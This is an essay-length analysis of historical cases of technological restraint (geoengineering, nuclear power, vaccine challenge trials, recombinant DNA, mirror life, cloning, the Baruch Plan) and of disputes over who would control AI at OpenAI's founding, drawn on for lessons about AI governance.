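Not everyone has shown that restraint. In April 2022, a startup called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulfur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. Climate scientists' disapproval has little effect on a founder who doesn't need their grants or good opinion. But the quantities were trivial, and anyone working on a larger scale is easier to stop. According to Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), the city council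 of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected an outdoor experiment there after residents complained that its organizers had avoided public scrutiny.

Countries with much the same nuclear technology made opposite choices about using it. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany decided on its final phase-out that same year, after the Fukushima accident. The United States never banned reactors, but its safety regulator kept tightening the rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023) reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, and that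 between 1978 and 2013 nobody in the country started a reactor that was later finished.

Heninger estimates how much money and how many lives the United States lost this way by supposing that nuclear plants replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year. Under looser regulation, nuclear power might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, which would save $16 billion a year. Coal causes roughly 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. These are upper estimates, because by 2022 American plants were generating twice as much electricity from gas as from coal, and replacing gas would save hardly any money and about 2,000 lives a year. The German figures are firmer because economists studied an actual closure. Shutting half of Germany's reactors added $3.4 billion a year in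 operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 deaths a year, while saving $0.2 billion a year on waste and accident risk.

This restraint has lasted about four decades in Italy and the United States, but it may soon end in the United States. Technology firms now want reactors to power their data centers, and the Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) counts these firms among the main backers of an American nuclear revival.

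The third study is about human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately infect them. Such a trial takes about two months and needs few people, while a conventional trial needs thousands of volunteers and enough time for them to be exposed to the disease by chance. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an advocacy group found 38,000 people in 166 countries who were willing to take part, but nobody ran a COVID-19 challenge trial until regulators had approved several vaccines on the basis of conventional trials.

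AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) attributes the delay largely to institutional review boards, the ethics committees that American law has required since 1974. A board will be blamed if somebody dies in a trial it approved, but is rarely criticized for blocking a useful one. Heninger estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and around 100,000 lives. A cruder method, comparing deaths in the years before and after vaccination began, gives only 20,000 lives saved.

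Even two months looks like an overestimate, because preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months, according to the study. If preparation had begun in January 2020, when scientists published the virus's genome, the trial would have started in September at the earliest and finished in November, when the conventional trials reported. To gain time, researchers would have had to skip most of the preparation, at greater risk to the volunteers. The ethicist quoted in *Vaccine Challenge Trials Present Ethical Issues to IRBs, HRPPs* also doubted that challenge trials would save time, because researchers would still need conventional trials to learn whether a vaccine was safe for old and sick people.

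As Korzekwa points out, the main weakness of all three studies is that it is often unclear who could have collected the huge sums involved. For example, a utility that builds a reactor can't collect the value of cleaner air, which goes to everyone who breathes it. If no particular person or company stood to make the trillion dollars, then none had to resist the temptation to make it.

### Maas's longer list

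Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, describes a much broader survey of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, many of which still need proper investigation. He discusses some of them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust" weapons. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they considered or began.

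Maas thinks observers overestimate how inevitable technologies are because the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed are well known, while weapons that nobody built get little attention and may leave no record. Maas also finds that states dropped some promising projects because of public pressure, treaty commitments, infighting or fear of the risks. People tend to assume that the experts in such cases found the project wouldn't work, and that the state would otherwise have raced to finish it, but this is only sometimes what happened.

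It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and overlook technical and economic limits, and some examples on the list could encourage it. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries were heavy and held little energy, and electric cars came back once batteries had improved. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous, but they were also expensive, and unnecessary once missiles could do the job. Maas also suggests that early investment in rule-based AI may have held back neural networks, the basis of today's models, by decades. That might be right, but for most of those decades computers were too slow to train useful neural networks.

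Other entries are not cases of restraint. Weavers worked for five thousand years before somebody introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, apparently because nobody had thought of it sooner. This delay counts against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. The 160 entries are therefore best treated as leads to investigate. Even if nine in ten failed on technical or economic grounds, the remaining 16 would be enough to refute the view that restraint never happens, but far too few to show that it is normal.

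### Four cases from biology

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms). They feared that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumor virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Those rules included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory for the riskier work. The US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded in 1976, then relaxed them over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 a company had used the technique to make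 human insulin.

The full pause lasted about seven months. It ended because the scientists had found precautions they trusted, not because a rival forced them to resume. But most of the people who judged the risk also wanted to do the experiments, and the organizers kept biological warfare off the agenda.

The United States renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, making or stockpiling them, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not officially acknowledge the leak until 1992, under President Boris Yeltsin. Negotiators later tried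 to add inspections to the convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected their draft.

Korzekwa cites the Soviet program as the best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. The program also shows the risk of drawing conclusions too early, since an observer in 1978 would have counted the convention as a clear success.

The most recent case is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. The molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same set. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite set, so immune systems and natural predators might not recognize it. In December 2024 a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating one and published a 299-page technical report on the dangers. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we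 should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds.

As of November 2026, mirror life is still hypothetical. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, think scientists might create it in 10 to 30 years. Almost every expert who has commented opposes it, yet Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that no established mechanism exists for making that decision.

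In July 2026 the same think tank published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), which calls on the United States to commit to not building mirror life even if it suspects that others are trying. This reverses the usual argument about AI, that holding back only changes who builds it. A mirror bacterium would threaten the country that made it as much as any other, so there is no advantage in being first and little to lose by abstaining. Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts this with the early nuclear age, when the weapons already existed and gave their owners a strategic advantage.

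People also confidently predicted that nobody could stop human cloning. Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and two years later the physicist Richard Seed wrote: "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will." In 2001 *Wired* magazine's cover announced that somebody would clone a human within twelve months. Nobody is known to have done so since. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* attributes the forecasts to a false picture of the lone, rule-breaking genius. Dolly took 277 attempts, and a human cloning project would have needed a laboratory, money and a team of people willing to deceive their university and wreck their careers.

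### Are substitutes the explanation?

Mechanize puts the restraint on nuclear power down to its close substitutes. The table sets out the seven cases with that explanation in mind.

| Technology | Incentive | Close substitute? | Who could stop it | Could others check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Trillions of dollars a year worldwide, perhaps $10 billion for one large country | None as cheap | Scientists, funders, local councils | Yes, at full scale | No large-scale use |
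| Nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year, cleaner air | Yes: coal, gas, later wind and solar | Governments, regulators, voters | Yes | Italy rejected it, France embraced it |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Possibly earlier vaccines | Yes: conventional trials | Ethics boards, drug regulators | Yes | None until vaccines had approval |
| Recombinant DNA | New science and drugs | No | Researchers, then funders | Partly | Seven-month pause, then rules |
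| Biological weapons | Military | Partly: nuclear weapons, for states that had them | Each government | Hardly | Many states complied, the Soviet Union cheated |
| Mirror bacteria | Curiosity, some medical uses | Largely: mirror molecules made without a living cell | Scientists, funders, suppliers | Uncertain | Nobody can build one yet |
| Human cloning | Small private demand | None for a genetic copy | Governments, funders, universities | Partly | No known case |

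People have held back some technologies without substitutes. Only solar geoengineering would cool the planet for a few billion dollars a year. Cutting emissions fast enough would also prevent the damage, but would cost far more. Cloning is the only way to produce a genetic copy of a person, and Barnett and colleagues themselves call it "a genuine counterexample". Having a substitute also doesn't guarantee restraint. France built reactors even though it could have gone on burning imported fuel, as Italy did.

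The size and speed of the gain to whoever goes first seem to explain more. Cloning offered little to anyone but a few wealthy people. Geoengineering offers large benefits, but they would come slowly and go mostly to countries other than the one that used it. No technology in the table promised its first user a quick and overwhelming advantage. Mechanize's narrower rule, that attempts to prevent such a technology will fail, is therefore unrefuted, but mostly because it has hardly been tested. The closest thing to a test in Maas's survey is that states abandoned most nuclear weapons programs, though some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons for protection.

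Holding back a technology can also keep it uncompetitive, which may later seem to be the reason it was held back. The cost of a new technology usually falls by a roughly constant fraction each time total output doubles. Nuclear power followed that pattern until about 1970. When regulators and protesters slowed construction, engineers stopped learning how to build reactors cheaply, and Korzekwa thinks this is part of why the plants remain uncompetitive in many places. Someone looking at today's prices could conclude that nuclear power was always easy to do without. Similarly, if governments had stopped AI at its 2015 level, people might now say it never had much commercial promise.

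### How AI compares

AI lacks much of what made these cases manageable. Companies can collect a large share of the value it creates, which was seldom true of geoengineering or nuclear power. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay also observes that states and firms have found it easier to abandon projects when completion was distant and uncertain and there was nothing to sell until then. AI developers, by contrast, sell each model and use the revenue, or the promise of it, to finance the next.

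Advanced AI also has obvious military uses. States can still show restraint, as many did when they gave up biological weapons, but military uses give each state a reason to suspect the others of cheating. Without inspections, that suspicion can lead a state to cheat too, as the Soviet Union did when it secretly continued its biological weapons program after signing the 1972 ban.

A taboo among scientists kept geoengineering research to a paper or two a year because hardly anyone had built a career on it. Scientists' disapproval would now limit AI research far less, because AI already has a vast literature and a workforce with a great deal to lose.

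However, very few organizations can afford to train the most capable models. A government would have far fewer developers to watch than there were biology laboratories in 1974, and each developer depends on large buildings full of scarce chips. In this respect AI resembles nuclear power more than biological weapons, which a state can make in what looks like a vaccine factory. But Korzekwa notes that a half-built reactor is unmistakable, while a data center training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. They will also have more developers to watch as computing costs fall.

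Partial restraint might not be enough for AI. A country that builds half as many nuclear reactors roughly halves its risk, but if a single AI system could endanger everyone, restraint as patchy as the world's restraint on nuclear power would fail. That danger would also weaken the motive to race, because a system that its builders can't control would be no more useful to them than a mirror bacterium. But most people building advanced AI expect to control it, whereas biologists largely agree that mirror bacteria couldn't be controlled.

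The cases also differ in who decided. Italians rejected nuclear power in referendums, while the French government announced its program without a debate in parliament. A small number of climate scientists and campaigners have prevented geoengineering experiments in the name of billions of people, some of whom might want the experiments to go ahead. American ethics boards don't have to justify rejecting a study, and researchers cannot appeal. Korzekwa thinks a similar board for AI is worth considering because its members would not share in the profits. They also would not bear the consequences of an unnecessary refusal, so a legislature that created such a board would need to provide a way to overrule it.

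## The atomic bomb and the plan to put it under international control

Unlike geoengineering or cloning, the atomic bomb promised its first owner a quick and overwhelming advantage, so its history tests the claim that nobody can hold back such a technology. Mechanize cites nuclear weapons in support of that claim. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, takes encouragement from the later treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their arsenals.

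### The race against Germany

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, did the experiments that revealed nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus. Physicists in several countries soon saw that it might make a bomb possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, asked colleagues to keep their results from Germany, but a French team published anyway. Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that nuclear scientists in the United States adopted secrecy themselves, well before the government's bomb project began. Szilard also drafted the August 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb.

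The fear was reasonable, because Germany had discovered fission, had excellent physicists and controlled uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. But its researchers concluded that it would take at least five years to separate the uranium they needed. According to DW's *Why didn't the Nazis beat Oppenheimer to the nuclear bomb?*, Germany scrapped its weapons work in July 1942, and its scientists never achieved a chain reaction. General Leslie Groves took command of the Manhattan Project, the American effort, two months later. For almost all of the time that Groves was building factories, the United States was racing against a weapons program that Germany had already ended.

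Groves later explained that, without firm knowledge to the contrary, he had to assume Germany was working on a bomb at full capacity. That was a sensible rule in 1942, but in November 1944 scientists who had followed the Allied armies into Europe concluded that Germany was nowhere near building one. The project continued. Its leaders had never made the work conditional on a German threat, and Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September that they might use the bomb against Japan.

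The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project, with no visible effect on its schedule. He had joined to deter a German bomb, and according to the Nuclear Museum he was shocked in March 1944 to hear Groves say that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls that some colleagues stayed out of scientific curiosity and others because they hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan. CERN Courier reports that few people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, questioned whether to continue.

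In June 1945 seven scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, including Szilard and the group's chairman, James Franck, wrote a report to the government. The *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) predicted that the United States could keep the bomb to itself for only a few years. They wrote that an arms race would certainly follow unless nations set up effective international control. They wanted the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first, because a surprise attack would destroy the trust that such control required. The committee advising President Truman reconsidered on June 21 and still recommended using the bomb on Japan. In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned Truman not to use it unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, but the petition probably never reached him.

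Five countries had begun research, so somebody would probably have built a bomb without the Manhattan Project. But the American bomb sped up the Soviet one. Stalin ordered a crash program only in August 1945, after Hiroshima, and had his engineers copy the American process. This fits Fisher and Severini's warning that belief in a race helps to create one, since the United States spurred on the Soviet Union by setting out to beat Germany, which had stopped trying to build a bomb.

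### Who decided, and who knew

In 1941 Roosevelt restricted atomic policy to himself and five others: the vice president, the secretary of war, the army's chief of staff and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. A few congressional leaders were told about the bomb project in 1944 so that they could get it funded. The rest of Congress voted for most of the project's $1.9 billion without knowing what the money was for. Truman, who as a senator had investigated war spending, received a full briefing only after nearly two weeks as president.

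During the war the case for this secrecy was strong, since Germany and Japan could have learned from an open debate what to work on. Publication could still help a rival after the war. Days after Hiroshima the government released an official account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies of a translation. Zaidi and Dafoe mention another argument for secrecy in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which is that it sometimes lets officials make conciliatory offers that a hostile public would punish.

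But they think secrecy did more harm than good, and their evidence is persuasive. Spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team, gave Moscow the secrets anyway, while American officials who needed the facts went without them. In January 1946 American planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs to attack 17 Soviet cities, but the United States had only about seven bombs at the end of that year.

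Secrecy also made a bad forecast hard to challenge. Bush and Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, while Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty. Groves was counting on a secret effort to buy up the world's best uranium, so few people knew enough to dispute his estimate. Many officials also thought the Soviet economy was too weak for such a project, although one calculation in Zaidi and Dafoe's study puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at only about a fourteenth of one year's Soviet output. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

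In the *General Summary* of his account, Smyth wrote that in a free country "such questions should be debated by the people" and decided through their representatives. By the time the public could read this, officials had decided to build the bomb and drop it on two cities.

### An authority that would own the dangerous work

In January 1946 the United Nations created a commission to find ways to control atomic energy. To prepare the American position, the State Department appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, which enlisted five consultants. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, was its only nuclear physicist. The consultants wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

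The consultants first tried to design a system in which nations would run their own atomic plants, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. They unanimously concluded that it would fail. Most of the steps in making fuel for power and explosive for bombs are the same, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would not recognize a factory built on a principle they had never heard of. Above all, each nation would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a motive to cheat too.

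The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium, the raw materials of atomic energy. It would also run all the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the safer work under license, including most research and some power generation. Inspection would be much simpler, because any uranium mine or enrichment plant that the Authority did not control would be illegal, whatever its owner said it was for.

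The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that none would have a large advantage if the system collapsed and governments seized whatever was on their soil. This protected countries mostly by giving them time to respond, since a government that seized a plant would still need months to make a bomb.

The consultants believed that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the material, so that nobody could easily turn it into a bomb, but this did not work as they hoped. The plan also had a political difficulty, because the United States would keep making bombs until a later stage, for which the plan set no date.

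Like many AI developers today, these planners assumed that others would soon have the technology. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* states that the American monopoly "will inevitably disappear." But the planners concluded that the leading country should put the dangerous work under international control while it still had something to bargain with.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to merely present someone else's plan. In his speech of June 14, 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offenses such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or obstructing its work. Under the United Nations Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could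 veto such punishment. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters, and he estimated that a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, leaving too little time for long debates.

OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, treats enforcement as the one major change Baruch made. Zaidi and Dafoe find that he also gave private industry a larger part in mining and wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. The survey would have made the Soviet Union reveal its mines while the United States kept its bombs, and the Americans could then have withdrawn. Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace complained that Washington was asking Moscow to show its only two cards, its uranium and its scientific progress, before deciding whether to go on with the game.

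The veto got far more attention than it deserved. As Acheson and Wallace pointed out, if a country broke the treaty and started making bombs, the others could go to war with or without a Security Council vote. But Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to give way.

Five days after the speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a ban on making or using atomic weapons. States would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would stay. The United States would have had to disarm with no reliable way to check that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

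The Soviet Union later softened its stated position. Archival documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that in November Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection under the Security Council. At the end of December the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Talks continued until 1949 without agreement.

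### Why the talks failed

One explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and historians mostly agree. Stalin's crash program was already under way when the talks began. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country, where they could have found targets for an American attack and seen things the regime wanted to hide.

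Another explanation blames the American terms. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. This explanation has some support, since Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise. Strongly influenced by Groves's forecast, they thought that without a deal the United States would stay well ahead for decades. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

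Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would have failed even with fewer obstacles, and that a better American offer would probably not have changed the result. The deepest problem was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have looked to the Soviet Union like a threat to its survival. It was also hard to find a fair order of steps when only one side had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that an agreement might have been possible if the two countries had been equally strong, or if Stalin had died in 1945 and been replaced by more accommodating successors. The failure is therefore better evidence about two hostile states of unequal strength, one of them under Stalin, than about international control in general.

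Several American generals wanted to stop the Soviet bomb with a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one. An attack might have delayed the bomb, but the Soviet army would probably have occupied much of Europe and millions of people would have died. Keeping a monopoly on a technology can require actions that are worse than sharing it.

### From four nuclear states to nine

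Without an agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons. There were fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there might be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 unless efforts to prevent the spread succeeded.

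At most seven countries had the bomb in 1975, counting Israel, which has never admitted to having it, and India, which had tested a device the year before. Today nine countries have it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, usually gets much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, a UN-linked body with far weaker powers than the Authority proposed in 1946. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 could keep them, but promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and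 North Korea withdrew in 2003.

The treaty alone does not explain why fewer countries built the bomb than Kennedy had warned. Many countries had an American or Soviet security guarantee, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan to drop their programs. Kennedy also had reason to stress the danger, because he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests at the time. Still, dozens of countries that could have built a bomb did not.

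This history supports a narrow version of the claim that "it cannot be stopped," since two rivals who distrusted each other would not give up a decisive weapon that one already had and the other could soon build. But it is strong evidence against the broader claim that every state able to build such a weapon will do so. Boudreaux and colleagues, as Hatz reports, think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. That is an awkward precedent for AI, because the limits came after the leading states had armed themselves. Late limits could still prevent most of the harm if the main danger is that many people will misuse advanced AI, but they would be useless if the danger is that the first superintelligence escapes its builders' control.

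The treaty also let a few states keep powers that it denied to the rest, and they still have them more than half a century later. A similar arrangement for AI would give control to whichever countries were ahead when they signed it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history for governing AI. Hatz found general agreement among them that the two technologies differ greatly, but argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies ideas about deterrence and arms races, shows which policies are unlikely to work for AI, and reminds people that governments once seriously discussed giving up control of their most powerful technology.

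The comparison with AI works best for the physical inputs. The consultants of 1946 thought control was feasible because only uranium could start a chain reaction. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, they wrote, the problem would be vastly harder. The chips that train the most capable AI models are scarce, as uranium was, and very few companies can make them. But each time the cost of training a given model falls, the means to train it become easier to obtain. Chips also give off no radiation for inspectors to detect. And anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can copy them at almost no cost, while every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium.

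Dangerous work is also much harder to separate from safe work in AI than it was in atomic energy. An international body could have taken over uranium enrichment in 1946 without disturbing much of the economy, because atomic energy had hardly any commercial uses. The same chips do both kinds of AI work, and businesses everywhere already depend on them. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies do most of the work on AI, whereas the bomb belonged to governments from the start. Truman could have halted the American program with an order, but a president who wanted to stop AI development would have to impose that decision on companies, their investors and their customers.

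The history of espionage bears on Amodei's hope that democracies can gain a lead and use it to build more carefully. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded that, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the key ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Developers who leave safety work until the last stage, expecting a comfortable lead by then, might therefore have hardly any time for it. Espionage matters less to the argument for denying rivals chips, since spying can't supply them with data centers.

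Another difference is that a country can have enough nuclear weapons. Once a state can survive a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, more warheads add little to its security. This made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits on their arsenals. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop being useful, so even rivals with equal capabilities might keep racing.

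Hiroshima showed everyone what the bomb could do, and a catastrophic war had just made the public willing to consider radical proposals. The dangers of advanced AI are more disputed, and people may not see them demonstrated before the important decisions. On the other hand, a government that expected to lose control of its AI would have a reason to hold back, whereas Stalin had no such worry about the bomb.

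## OpenAI's founding and the dispute over who would control its AI

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, asked Elon Musk whether the firm should "start a Manhattan Project for AI." Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not." He wrote that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That December, Altman, Musk and a group of researchers announced OpenAI.

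The email is public because Musk later sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the messages that came out in court and others that OpenAI published to defend itself. Lawyers on both sides helped select the messages, so the collection has gaps. But the founders wrote most of them to each other years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of the founders' reasoning than anything either side has said since.

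### How inevitability led to OpenAI

In a few sentences Altman went from the claim that nobody could stop AI to the conclusion that his own side should build it. He gave no reasons for the claim and no date. The urgency came from Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014 and employed many of the best researchers. Google was a real rival, whereas the original Manhattan Project kept racing a German bomb program that had already ended. But Altman did not consider in the email whether anybody could slow Google down instead. He promised to support all regulation, then suggested in June delaying a public letter about it until the new laboratory was under way.

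The founders' main worry about Google was the concentration of power. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy." Altman's draft of the launch announcement said that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few." Neither man offered evidence in these messages that Google would be careless about safety.

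OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent a few people from controlling AI, but within six months of the first email, their reasoning had led them to plans that gave a few people control. In June 2015 Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all." By November the plan was for a board of Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, who would choose two outsiders to join them. The board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

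They also meant to spread power by publishing their research, but they never saw this as permanent. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving AI away could increase the danger. Sutskever answered that it would make sense to be less open as AI got closer. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should share the benefits, and that publishing helped with recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed. Two years later Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Musk's car company Tesla, pointed out that a laboratory too poor to compete with Google might be helping Google for free by publishing, since Google could copy any advance and run it on a far larger scale.

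### Musk's terms and the "AGI dictatorship"

By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed much more computing power than they could buy with donations. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 AI chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought AGI would eventually need less than $10 billion of hardware. DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016. According to OpenAI (2024), which the company published while Musk was suing it, he and the other founders agreed in the summer of 2017 to create a for-profit company. A message from that July supports this account. In it, Greg Brockman, another founder, reports Musk's view that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any longer.

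OpenAI's founders could not agree on who would run the company. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares and, by OpenAI's account, to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members and his influence to shrink to 25%, which he called his minimum.

The rules would not have guaranteed that Musk's final share would be that small. Investors in Musk's round would have appointed four directors and the ordinary shareholders three. A new director could have joined only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two of Musk's four could have kept the board at seven, where he would have had a majority.

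On September 20 Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI." Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought the negotiation had shown how much control mattered to him. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship," so they thought it was a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. They admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

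Musk answered nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. They said they would keep the nonprofit. In January 2018 Musk told them they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google," and he wanted Tesla to take over OpenAI. They refused, and he left the board in February.

The dispute exposes a weakness in the claim that the more responsible people should build advanced AI. The founders knew each other well and had the same stated goal, yet they could not agree that any one of them could be trusted to control the technology. The public, which knew far less about them, could not judge whom to trust either.

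### What became of the safeguards

OpenAI's nonprofit owned everything until March 2019, when it created a for-profit company to attract investors. In the draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk, OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars and had been unable to raise that much as a nonprofit. The nonprofit's board would control the new company. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year (Fortune, 2023) and billions more later.

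The new company also capped investors' profits. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own everything above the caps. A cap that high hardly matters to an ordinary company, but the founders were planning for an AGI that might earn almost unlimited sums.

The 2025 restructuring removed the caps and gave everyone ordinary shares. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when it looked as if one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many AGI companies. The cost to the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. One can compare the old arrangement with the nonprofit's new 26% stake by assuming, purely for illustration, that the capped claims of investors and employees totaled $1 trillion.

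| Value of the company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit is better off if the company does merely very well, but it loses most of the gains in the extreme case the founders designed the caps for.

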